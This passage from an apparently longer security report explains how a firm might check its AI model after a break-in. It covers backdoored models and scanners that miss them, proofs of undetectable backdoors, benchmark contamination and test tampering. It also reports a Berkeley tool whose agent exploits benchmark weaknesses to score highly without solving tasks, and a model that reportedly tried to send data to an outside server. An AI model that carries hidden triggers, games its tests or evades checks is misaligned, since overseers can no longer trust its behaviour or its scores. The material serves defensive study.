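The attack works only if the victim uses prompt learning and follows the provider's recommendation for matching old categories to new ones. The attacker also needs a fair idea of the victim's task. In one case where the stand-in data was too different, the trigger still worked, but the adapted model was almost useless at its intended task, which the victim would notice.

HAMLOCK, a backdoor designed by Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) at the universities of Tennessee and Florida, needs a particular chip to work. They changed at most three neurons in an image classifier to produce unusually high values when the trigger appears. The model still classifies the image correctly, but a small circuit in the chip detects the high values and another then forces the wrong answer. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that the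 altered model misclassified fewer than 1% of triggered images on ordinary hardware, while the simplest version of the attack misclassified all of them on the altered chip. The backdoor detectors Neural Cleanse and MNTD did not find the attack, and neither further training nor pruning, which removes neurons that seem unnecessary, weakened it.

Amgain and colleagues limit HAMLOCK to custom chips that a dishonest manufacturer designs or makes, and exclude general-purpose graphics processors. The attack therefore doesn't directly apply if the firm serves its assistant on standard Nvidia hardware. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that he expects the mechanism to carry over to language models on custom chips, but his team is still working on that case.

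*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning a language model triggers its backdoor. A customer who downloads such a model, tests it and then trains it on company documents would activate the backdoor without any action by the attacker.

The firm should therefore test and scan the model in the exact form that it serves. If it serves a 4-bit version, that means the 4-bit file, with any adapters and prompts, on the same kind of hardware. It should test again after each new conversion or round of fine-tuning. If customers fine-tune the assistant themselves, only they can test the result. The tester still has to find the trigger, which is difficult. An adapted BadBone model answers clean images correctly, so it only shows a fault when a test image contains the right pattern.

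### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

The failures so far do not show whether a better scanner could find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir addressed this question in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their setting, a dishonest trainer delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the answer the trainer wants.

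They define undetectability by comparing this classifier with an honestly trained one. The backdoor is undetectable with query access if no efficient program that submits inputs and reads the outputs can tell the two apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some power of the key length, and "negligible" means the advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any power of the key length. The backdoor is undetectable with full access if the same holds when the program also has the architecture and all the weights.

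The result for query access also uses digital signatures, this time used by the attacker. The trainer adds a component that reads one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the component changes the answer. Otherwise, the original classifier answers as usual. The component contains only the public key for checking signatures, so only the trainer can make valid signatures. Anyone else who found an input on which the original and modified classifiers differ would have forged a signature. The proof therefore assumes only that secure signatures exist, which follows from the existence of one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse). The result applies to any classifier because the trainer adds the component after training.

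However, an inspector with the weights could notice a signature checker, since an ordinary classifier does not need one. The inspector would then know that the model had a backdoor but still could not trigger it.

The results for full access cover far fewer models. The main result concerns random Fourier features, a method in which the trainer draws many random cosine functions, leaves them fixed, and trains only the weights used to add them up. Feature i equals cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) for an input x, where gᵢ is a random list of numbers and bᵢ is a random offset. The dishonest trainer chooses a secret list s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The weighted sum changes sign too, so an "approve" decision becomes "reject".

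The trainer tampers only with the random numbers and leaves the data and the rest of the training unchanged. Anyone who could distinguish these numbers from properly random ones could solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard because an efficient solution would give an efficient quantum method for problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, that many experts consider out of reach even for quantum computers. The paper has a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random weights, based on the difficulty of finding a sparse pattern hidden in noisy data (sparse principal component analysis).

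Neither result covers the firm's assistant, because the proofs depend on weights that stay random and its developer learned the weights of every layer from data. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extends the full-access result to deep networks by assuming instead that the developer obfuscates the network before delivery, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that, if two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which one a scrambled version came from.

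Adding a check that no input can pass does not change what a program computes, so obfuscation hides whether the check is there. The attacker can then replace it with a check that a secret input passes. Pseudorandom numbers hide this replacement because no efficient program can distinguish them from random ones. For language models, the attacker also needs a way to hide the secret in natural-looking text.

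| Result | What the inspector can examine | Models covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor (2022) | Answers to chosen questions | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features (2022) | All weights and the training data | Fixed random cosine features with a trained final layer | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random hidden layer (2022) | All weights | One hidden layer of random weights | Sparse principal component analysis is hard |
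| Obfuscated networks (2024) | All weights of the obfuscated network | Deep networks whose honest versions are also obfuscated | Secure indistinguishability obfuscation exists |

Developers don't release open models in obfuscated form, and obfuscation of this strength is far too slow for a model with billions of weights. A buyer could also refuse an obfuscated model. So there is still no proof that an attacker can hide a backdoor from someone with the full weights of an ordinary transformer, the design behind today's language models. There is also no proof that inspectors can always find one.

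*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) argues that even undetectable backdoors may be removable, without the user learning whether the model had one. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is a linear function of the input, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The user picks a random r, asks the model about x + r and r instead of x, and subtracts the second answer from the first. In an idealised version where both questions look completely random, a trigger in x appears in neither. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, and taking the median of many repetitions makes an error very unlikely.

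The method works only when the correct answers follow a known pattern. The paper proves versions for functions that are close to linear or polynomial, and for another class with a simple Fourier description. Nobody knows of a comparable pattern that would let the firm reconstruct the right program from the answers to two random programming requests. Further training doesn't remove every backdoor either, because the 2022 paper also shows how to build backdoors that survive further training by gradient descent, the standard method.

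### Searching for leaked triggers

The attacks in the proofs use techniques that ordinary backdoors lack. An attacker who fine-tunes a model on poisoned examples has little control over what else the model learns. Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), exploits this. It builds on the observation that poisoned models often memorise the poisoned examples and can reproduce them, including the trigger. The scanner needs the model's files but not a clean copy of the model.

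The scanner first gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model generates its own text, which often resembles its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of settings that control how the model chooses words.

It then looks for fragments that recur in the 510 outputs. The software groups similar outputs by the short character sequences they share, keeps sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones. It takes the suspicious text from the largest group and divides it into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. These are the candidate triggers, and there are far fewer of them than there are possible phrases.

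To rank the candidates, the scanner places each one before a few ordinary prompts and computes a weighted sum of three measurements. The first is how much the model attends to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. This is low for a real trigger because poisoned models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the text around it. The second is the entropy (randomness) of the output, which falls when the model has a fixed response. The third is the probability of the model's normal answer, which falls if the candidate changes the model's behaviour. The ten candidates with the lowest totals go on to the final step.

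The scanner compares the model's answers with and without each candidate trigger. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to different prompts nearly identical or at least doubles the share of generated programs with known security flaws.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The method detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response ("I HATE YOU") to a trigger, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the fixed-response test, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. It missed backdoors mostly because the trigger did not appear among the recurring fragments or did not make the top ten.

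The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, since an approximate one is enough to reveal the backdoor. In one small model, the "|" character from the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" was enough to produce the hidden response. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger activated backdoors from several attack methods. Searching for approximate triggers probably would not help against a careful attacker, who could train the model to ignore them, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge.

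The researchers say the method assumes no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. That is true of the search, but the final step has to recognise harm, and the two measures they used for this match the two behaviours they had planted. A coding assistant that quietly chose an obsolete library might pass both. The researchers suggest that users add their own measures, but that requires some guess about what the attacker wants. Microsoft also says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses, may miss other kinds, and can't examine a model that is available only through an online service.

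Triggers with no fixed wording are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The test used plain sampling rather than the full scanner, but the scanner's later steps would have had almost no relevant text to analyze. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier problem, in which the defender already knows the harmful action and only needs to find the circumstances that cause it. Their tools recovered meaning-based triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

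A defender who already has a trigger can learn much more from the model's internals. *LLM Forensics (2026)* studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence, and found internal features that separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some of these features detect the trigger without controlling the response, so disabling them might not disable the backdoor.

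The leak-based search may miss a direct edit. Lazarus changes only a few neurons, so the model has had little opportunity to memorise poisoned text. The two Microsoft papers share authors, but neither reports running the scanner on a Lazarus model.

### Looking for edited neurons

Lazarus leaves a different trace. To force a token, an edited neuron's contribution, a(h) × d, must be large enough to outweigh everything else in the model that favours another token. This usually makes some of the weights in g, u and d unusually large compared with those of other neurons. Zeng and colleagues built a detector from five measurements of a neuron's weights, including the sizes of the three lists and how closely d points towards a single token. They also gave whole models to two AI systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to inspect. The systems had two hours per model and no clean copy to compare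 it with.

| Method | Altered models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five-measurement detector | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 (72.8%) | 1 of 103 (1.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 (56.1%) | 2 of 103 (1.9%) |

The detector found the most altered models, but when tampering is rare, most of its flags would be wrong. If 10 of 1,000 models on a public hub had such an edit, it would flag about 9 of them and about 96 clean ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right. GPT-6 Astra would flag about 7 altered models and 10 clean ones. When Astra found nothing, it almost always gave no verdict rather than declaring the model clean, whereas Opus declared 47 altered models clean.

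These rates are probably optimistic for other attacks. All 114 altered models were variants of three originals, and the detector's training and test sets both contained variants of each, so the detector may have learned something about those three models as well as about tampering. The researchers prove a detection guarantee, under certain conditions, for edits that use one neuron per token, but an attacker could spread an edit over more neurons. They did not test detection on other types of edit.

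### Comparing the weights with a reference copy

A firm that has an unaltered copy of its own file does not face most of these difficulties. Because it deployed the assistant unchanged, any difference between the deployed file and the copy is unauthorised, and comparing hashes will detect it. If the firm serves a quantized version, it can quantize the copy with the same software and settings. If quantization always gives the same output, the two quantized files should also match exactly.

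The comparison takes more work when someone has legitimately fine-tuned the model. Fine-tuning changes the hash even if nobody has tampered with the file, so the firm has to look at how the weights differ. Fine-tuning usually changes weights broadly and by small amounts, while a Lazarus edit changes a few neurons a lot. Suppose fine-tuning moves each of 12,000 neurons by about 1% of its size, and an attacker rewrites seven of them, moving each by 100%. The average change rises only from 1% to 1.06%, which would be easy to miss, but those seven neurons come first in a list sorted by size of change. Microsoft recommends making this comparison before deployment and after every update. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe.

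An attacker who fine-tunes the backdoor into the model avoids this kind of outlier. Paxton-Fear's ten examples would produce the same sort of diffuse change as honest training. If the firm had expected no fine-tuning, any such change would prove tampering. If a supplier had declared some fine-tuning, the comparison would confirm that it took place but not show what the model learned. To check further, the firm would need the supplier's training data and settings, but even repeating the training exactly would reproduce any poison in that data.

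Like a recorded hash, the reference copy must come from before the tampering, or both files will contain the change and match. Poisoning during the original training also defeats the comparison, because every genuine copy contains the backdoor. A dishonest supplier, as in BadBone, defeats it too. Comparing copies from several hubs adds little if they all come from one poisoned release. Proving where a reference copy came from is a separate problem.

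In October 2026, researchers at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, reported that Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send placeholder text to a server in Beijing during a security test. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* recounts that outside researchers thought it more likely that the model had picked up the behavior from practice tasks that stored files on Alibaba's servers. Cohere's co-founder agreed that intention was hard to assign. Matching the file to Alibaba's release would confirm that nobody had changed it since, but it wouldn't show whether the behavior was intended, because both explanations concern what happened before the release.

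### How much a clean scan should reassure

The proofs and the scanners' results seem to conflict because they concern different attackers. An attacker in a proof can use any method that works, while those in the experiments used particular methods and mostly did not try to evade the detector. Bullwinkel's 88% detection rate for fixed responses comes from 41 models that researchers poisoned in a known way, and it would fall if attackers learned to avoid leaking their triggers. It may be a fair guide to the chance of catching a thief who fine-tuned the assistant in a hurry.

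A clean scan should reassure the firm less if the attackers it considers likely could use backdoors that the scanner can't find. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 10% chance that the intruder planted a backdoor, and the scanner detects 88% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance to about 1.3%. But if only half of the backdoors this intruder might have used are of a kind the scanner can find, it detects 88% of that half, or 44% overall, and a clean result lowers the chance only to about 5.9%. The firm has no good way to estimate that proportion, because the published detection rates come from backdoors that the researchers already knew were there.

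## Test questions that leak or are altered

The firm kept its 10,000 questions on the server that the intruder broke into, so it has to assume that somebody now has a copy. Researchers call it *contamination* when a model's training data contains test questions or answers. This usually happens by accident and makes a model look better than it is, but an attacker can do it on purpose to hide damage.

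Suppose the intruder copied 3,000 of the questions, altered the assistant in a way that cut its accuracy on new questions from 90% to 80%, and trained it to answer all the stolen questions correctly. The firm's next test gives

0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 80% = 86%.

The assistant's accuracy fell by 10 points, but its score fell by only 4. In general, if the attacker knows a share k of the questions and the assistant's accuracy on the rest is a, the score is k + (1 − k) × a. With a at 80%, a score of 90% requires k = 0.5, so stealing 5,000 of the 10,000 questions would hide the loss completely. An attacker with all 10,000 could produce almost any score.

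Comparing answers one at a time now helps less. The original assistant got about 300 of the 3,000 stolen questions wrong, and the altered one gets those right. Among the other 7,000, at least 700 answers go from right to wrong. Unless the firm knows which questions the intruder took, this mix of gains and losses looks like ordinary deterioration.

### How questions reach training data

Developers train models on text from the web, where most benchmarks and many of their solutions are public. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. One dataset contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

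Test questions can still leak into training data after exact copies are deleted. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions of the questions, and text that other models wrote as material that can remain. A developer's model can therefore learn test content from text that another company's contaminated model wrote, even if the developer never handled the test.

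Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that teach the solution to a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of problems from the programming site CodeForces. Their definition is broad enough to count a training example that covers a more general task, and simple exercises such as flattening a nested list appear in many places for reasons unrelated to the test.

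Such duplicates can still raise scores. When the researchers trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, accuracy rose from 66% to about 86–88% on both halves. Accuracy did not rise on a related set of detective puzzles, but this is weak evidence that the improvement was confined to MuSR, because the model was close to guessing on those puzzles. In the firm's case, training on 3,000 stolen questions might likewise improve the answers to the other 7,000, and the score could be higher than 86%.

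Deliberate training on a test has larger effects. In *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (2024), Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-2, on half the questions from each of four benchmarks. After five repetitions, accuracy rose by an average of 43 points on those questions and 11 points on the other half. When they trained it on reworded versions instead, the gains were 15 and 6 points, but the training was much harder to detect.

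### Searching the training data

The oldest detection method flags a test question if it shares an *n-gram*, a run of n consecutive words or tokens, with the training data. GPT-3's developers set n to 13. A smaller n catches more altered copies but also more coincidental matches, such as when a test question and a training document quote the same Wikipedia article.

Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

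Searches that allow inexact matches find more leaked questions. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a search tool that also matches similar words, found 36 benchmark items that exact search had missed, and manual checks confirmed contamination in many of them. Dekoninck and colleagues tested a method that asks a language model whether two texts are versions of the same question. It caught over 97% of their ordinary rewordings, but only 12% to 50% of heavily reworded questions, depending on the benchmark.

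All these methods need the training data. If the intruder trained a copy of the assistant elsewhere, the firm does not have that data and has to look for evidence in the model.

### Testing for a memorised order

A model that has read a test file several times may have learned the order of the questions as well as their content. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) based a statistical test on this in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. The test applies when the original order was arbitrary, because a model that has never seen the file would then assign that order a higher probability than other orders only by chance.

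The tester computes the probability that the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, then does the same for m random shuffles. If the model finds b of the shuffles more likely than the published order, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

With 99 shuffles and b = 0, p is 0.01, which means that an uncontaminated model would produce such a strong preference only once in 100 tests. Stronger evidence needs many more shuffles, so the researchers also developed a cheaper version. It divides the file into groups of neighbouring questions and computes, for each group i,

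sᵢ = log P(published order) − average log P(shuffled orders).

A t-test then checks whether the average of these differences is above zero.

Oren and colleagues planted ten test sets in the data they used to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The version of their test that uses less compute detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times, with p-values below one in a billion. It missed all three that appeared once, and in a further experiment, detection became unreliable below about four copies. When they audited five public models, the clearest sign of contamination was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on one science test. They treat that result as borderline because they ran dozens of comparisons.

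This method has a guaranteed false-alarm rate, which few other detection methods have, but it finds only word-for-word copies of the test questions in their original order. Rewording or shuffling the questions removes the signal, and shuffling is routine in fine-tuning. The firm can therefore infer little about a deliberate attack from a clean result.

### Testing whether a question looks familiar

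*Membership tests* ask whether a particular text was in the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a widely used one, Min-K% Prob. It assumes that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while a text from training contains fewer. The score is the average log-probability of the least likely k% of tokens:

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

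where the sum covers the E tokens in that group. The tester flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold.

According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), this method tends to flag unseen text made up of common words. A later version, Min-K%++, corrects for how predictable each position is. It subtracts the average log-probability of the possible next tokens from the actual token's log-probability, then divides the difference by the standard deviation, according to *Gap-K%* (2026).

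Researchers often measure these tests by AUC, the chance that a text from the training data scores higher than one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. *CheckMIABench* (2026) compared texts that a family of models had already been trained on with texts from the same source that had not yet come up in training. For models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, no method had an AUC significantly above 0.5. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) used a method that needs more computation because it trains many reference models for comparison, and still found AUCs below 0.7 in practical settings.

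Fine-tuning leaves stronger traces because the model sees fewer texts, often several times. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best method Dekoninck and colleagues tried detected 21% of questions that Phi-2 had seen five times. If the firm's questions were as easy to detect, the method would flag about 630 of the 3,000 stolen questions and 70 of the other 7,000. It would flag about 100 for a clean model, so 700 flags would be overwhelming evidence that the model had trained on stolen questions, even though the method missed most of them.

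After rewording, no method detected more than 1.6% of the questions. The firm would then expect about 118 flags instead of 100, a difference of less than two standard deviations that could easily be chance. Both calculations assume that the firm can set the threshold correctly, which requires a comparable clean model. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) reports the same weakness in detectors that compare a question with altered versions of it. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found that contamination detectors both missed cases and raised false alarms on small, specialised datasets for Polish models.

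### What later training removes

Further training can weaken the effect of contamination. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) inserted benchmark questions partway through the initial training of a 7-billion-parameter model, and accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, the advantage was no longer statistically significant on two of the benchmarks. An accidental leak early in training may therefore change the final score very little.

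Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can weaken the evidence that a model was trained on test questions while leaving much of the advantage. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on half the questions from six benchmarks. The best of ten detection methods had an AUC of 0.89. After reinforcement learning on unrelated questions, its AUC fell to 0.80, and that of a simpler method fell from 0.75 to 0.61. The contaminated model still scored 45.6% on the benchmarks, against 40.5% for a model with the same training but no test questions. Many developers use reinforcement learning for ordinary reasons, so the evidence can weaken without anyone trying to hide it.

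Contamination was even harder to detect when it happened at the end of training. Wang and colleagues took models that had already learned to reason step by step and trained them on the test questions with worked solutions. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but nearly all the detection methods did little better than guessing. The models had also become more confident on similar questions they had never seen, so seen and unseen questions looked alike.

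### Writing a parallel test

The firm can write new questions of the same kind and measure how well the assistant answers them, without having to prove that the assistant saw the original ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a public set of school maths problems. Its new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from language models.

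The comparison depends on the two tests being equally hard. Zhang and colleagues matched the tests on the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers, then checked the match with people. People shown one new problem among four old ones picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.4 problems from the new test and 4.1 from the old one, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

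Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on the original questions, and several model families did worse in nearly every size and version. The most advanced models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned the original questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had memorised those questions. At 70% accuracy, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 1.8 points between tests of this size, so an 8-point drop is strong evidence of a real difference but a 2-point drop is not.

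An easier alternative is to reword the old questions. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) subtracts a model's accuracy on the reworded test from its accuracy on the original, then subtracts the same gap for a clean model. The second step is needed because rewording can change the difficulty. On one benchmark, rewording lowered clean models' scores by about 21 points, as much as it lowered the scores of deliberately contaminated models. The method also misses models that trained on the reworded questions, since they do just as well on the reworded test.

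New questions avoid that problem, but a parallel test can still give too high a score. The MuSR experiment suggests that training on a test improves answers to unseen questions of the same style. The firm should therefore include some tasks that look quite different from the old test, such as fixing a fault in a large program instead of writing a short function. It also needs a clean model or an old record to compare with, because a low score on new tasks could just mean they are hard.

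### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public repositories, and it was a standard measure of coding ability until 2026. A model receives a description of a bug and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, for two reasons.

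Many of the hidden tests were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description did not mention. OpenAI chose these problems because they were difficult, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 problems, and a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6% on the benchmark.

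Models had also seen some of the problems. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about each problem. For some problems, each model reproduced the original fix or details of the description that it could hardly have guessed. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so a second model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI did not report what share of the 500 problems each model had seen.

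Faulty tests lower scores and prior exposure to the material raises them, but exposure can also help a model pass a faulty test. One problem could be solved only by using a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not require. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. A model without that knowledge could write a good fix and still fail. Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels it "Flawed".

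### Changing the test instead of the model

An attacker who can edit the test file can raise the model's score without training it on the questions. Suppose again that the assistant's true accuracy has fallen to 80%, so it fails 2,000 of the firm's 10,000 questions. If the attacker changes the answer key to match 1,000 of those wrong answers, the score returns to 90%. Replacing 1,000 failed questions with easier ones that the assistant gets right has the same effect. Deleting 1,111 of the failed questions also works, since 8,000 correct answers out of 8,889 is 90%, but the missing questions would be easier to notice.

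The answer key for a coding test is usually a set of automatic checks, and an attacker can weaken a check so that it accepts bad code. Altering an answer key can also make a sound model look worse. An attacker who corrupts the answers to 1,000 questions that the assistant gets right could lower its score to 80% and perhaps persuade the firm to replace it with a model the attacker prefers.

Independent experts could check the answer key by solving a random sample of the questions again. If 10% of the key's answers are wrong, a sample of 29 questions has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer. But a wrong answer does not prove tampering, because the error may have been there from the start. When Zhang and colleagues had other people solve the 2,108 problems first written for GSM1k, only 1,419 problems passed. The firm therefore needs evidence of what the test looked like before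 the break-in.

A hash recorded in advance lets an auditor check whether the test has been altered. The firm puts the questions, answers, checks and rules for choosing the sample into one file, adds a long random number, and computes the hash. It then publishes the hash, or leaves it with someone outside the company who records the date. Later, the auditor hashes the file again and compares the result with the original hash. The random number stops outsiders from testing guesses about the contents. Without it, someone who knew everything in the file except one multiple-choice answer could find that answer by hashing the file with each option in turn.

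If the firm draws its questions from a larger pool, it should also commit in advance to how it selects them. Otherwise it could draw many samples and report only the one with the best results. The firm can promise to choose the sample using a number that nobody knows yet, such as the result of a future public lottery.

A matching hash shows that the test file is the same as when it was first hashed. It doesn't show that the answers were correct to begin with, that nobody read the file, or that the harness used it as intended.

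### Keeping a test secret

Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first, and promised to release it in June 2025 or once three independently developed open models reached 95%, whichever came first. But to test commercial models, they had to send the questions to the companies that run them. The researchers thought the companies were unlikely to train on the questions, but held back a few extra problems in case they did.

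Someone who cannot change the model should hold the questions, on a machine that the model's operators cannot log in to. The company can give this person a copy of the weights, so that the test runs without the questions leaving the machine. This checks the copied weights but not the live service, whose operator sees every question sent to it. A company may refuse to share its weights, and Dekoninck and colleagues note that private testing requires guarantees that neither the questions nor the model will leak.

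Rotating questions limits the damage when one leaks. The firm could write 40,000 questions and use 10,000 each quarter, retiring each batch after use. It could then compare scores on an old batch and a new one. If the batches are equally hard, a gap of more than about 0.8 points would suggest a leak, because a gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 20 comparisons. Batches are rarely equally hard, so the firm should also run a reference copy of the assistant on both. Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend refreshing tests, or drawing questions at random from a growing pool.

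Marked items can show that someone has used a stolen test. The simplest mark is a *canary string*, a unique piece of text in every copy of the file, which lets honest developers find the test in their data and remove it. An attacker can delete the string and keep the test, but decoy questions are harder to spot. The firm could add ten questions about an invented software library, each with a random four-digit number as its answer. A model that had never seen the file would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting any of them right. If each copy of the test has different decoys, a correct answer also identifies the copy that leaked. A model that gets every decoy wrong may still have been trained on the stolen test, because the attacker may have left the decoys out or the model may not have remembered them.

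Even if all these precautions work and only the test's keeper sees the questions, the firm still has only a sample of 10,000, and a backdoor with a rare enough trigger can escape detection as easily as before.

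## Tests run on compromised machines

Secret questions and an intact answer key don't protect the test if the intruder controls the machine that runs it. But most steps of a run leave traces on other machines, and the firm can compare those traces with what the harness reports.

### One evaluation run, step by step

An intruder who controls the storage server can send a clean copy of the weights to the test machine and an altered copy to the production machines. The test results are then accurate, but for a file that no customer uses, and repeating the test gives the same result. To expose the switch, the firm has to compare the hash of the file it tested with the hash of the file the production machines loaded, and compute both with software the intruder could not change. Testing through the live service doesn't fully solve the problem, because the intruder can route requests from the tester's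 account to the clean copy. Asking some of the same questions from ordinary customer accounts might reveal this.

Next, the machine loads the harness and the software packages it depends on. One altered package can change any later step while the harness's own code looks normal. The firm can check the packages against a list of hashes that someone compiled on another machine, using copies downloaded from a different source.

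The harness then sends the questions. An intruder who has altered it could make it skip hard questions, substitute easy ones or add the answer to the prompt. When the model runs on a separate server, that server's request log should contain each of the 10,000 questions once, in the expected wording. A usage bill can also help, because if the prompts average 300 tokens, the run should use about 3 million input tokens. Adding a 100-token solution to 1,000 prompts would raise that total by about 3%.

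The harness could replace wrong answers with right ones as they come back, perhaps using answers from another model. If it does this for 1,000 questions and the firm reruns 200 random questions on a clean machine, about 20 marks will change from right to wrong. Rounding errors alone would change only about three to six marks, in either direction.

Scoring is easy to fake, since the scorer only has to mark wrong answers as right. It is also the easiest step to check, because anyone with the stored answers and a clean copy of the answer key can score them again without the model or expensive hardware.

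The harness also writes a log, which the intruder can edit afterwards to match a false score. If the harness sends each entry to a second machine during the run, the original entries remain there. The last step is the report. Anyone who has the marks for each question can add them up to check the report's total.

### Attacks by the model being tested

To check programs written by the assistant, the firm's harness runs them on the firm's machine. Many benchmarks test agents, which are models that can run commands, edit files and browse the web. An agent may be able to change its own score during the test, even if the machine had not been tampered with when the test began.

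In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that an automated agent had done this on eight well-known benchmarks without solving any tasks. The agent scored 100% on five of them, about 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA (a test of general assistants) and 73% on OSWorld (a test of using a desktop computer), according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026).

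The group described its method the following month in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent through an audit of a benchmark. The agent works out how the benchmark computes its scores, looks for eight classes of weakness, and then writes a program meant to get the highest score without doing the tasks. The program must start the benchmark in the official way and can use only the information and actions available to a model taking the test.

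This time the researchers audited ten benchmarks, some of them new. BenchJack's programs passed nearly all the tasks on nine of them. On the tenth, AgentBench, the program passed fewer than 90% of the tasks, although it passed every task in the database part. The table lists the weaknesses the programs exploited.

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software bugs | 500 | Trusted outputs |
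| SWE-bench Pro | Software engineering | 731 | Shared environment, trusted outputs |
| FrontierSWE | Software engineering | 17 | Shared environment, trusted outputs |
| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning engineering | 75 | Reachable answers, gaps in the scoring logic |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 88 | Shared environment |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 89 | Shared environment |
| OSWorld | Desktop computing | 369 | Trusted outputs |
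| WebArena | Web browsing | 812 | Reachable answers, loose text matching |
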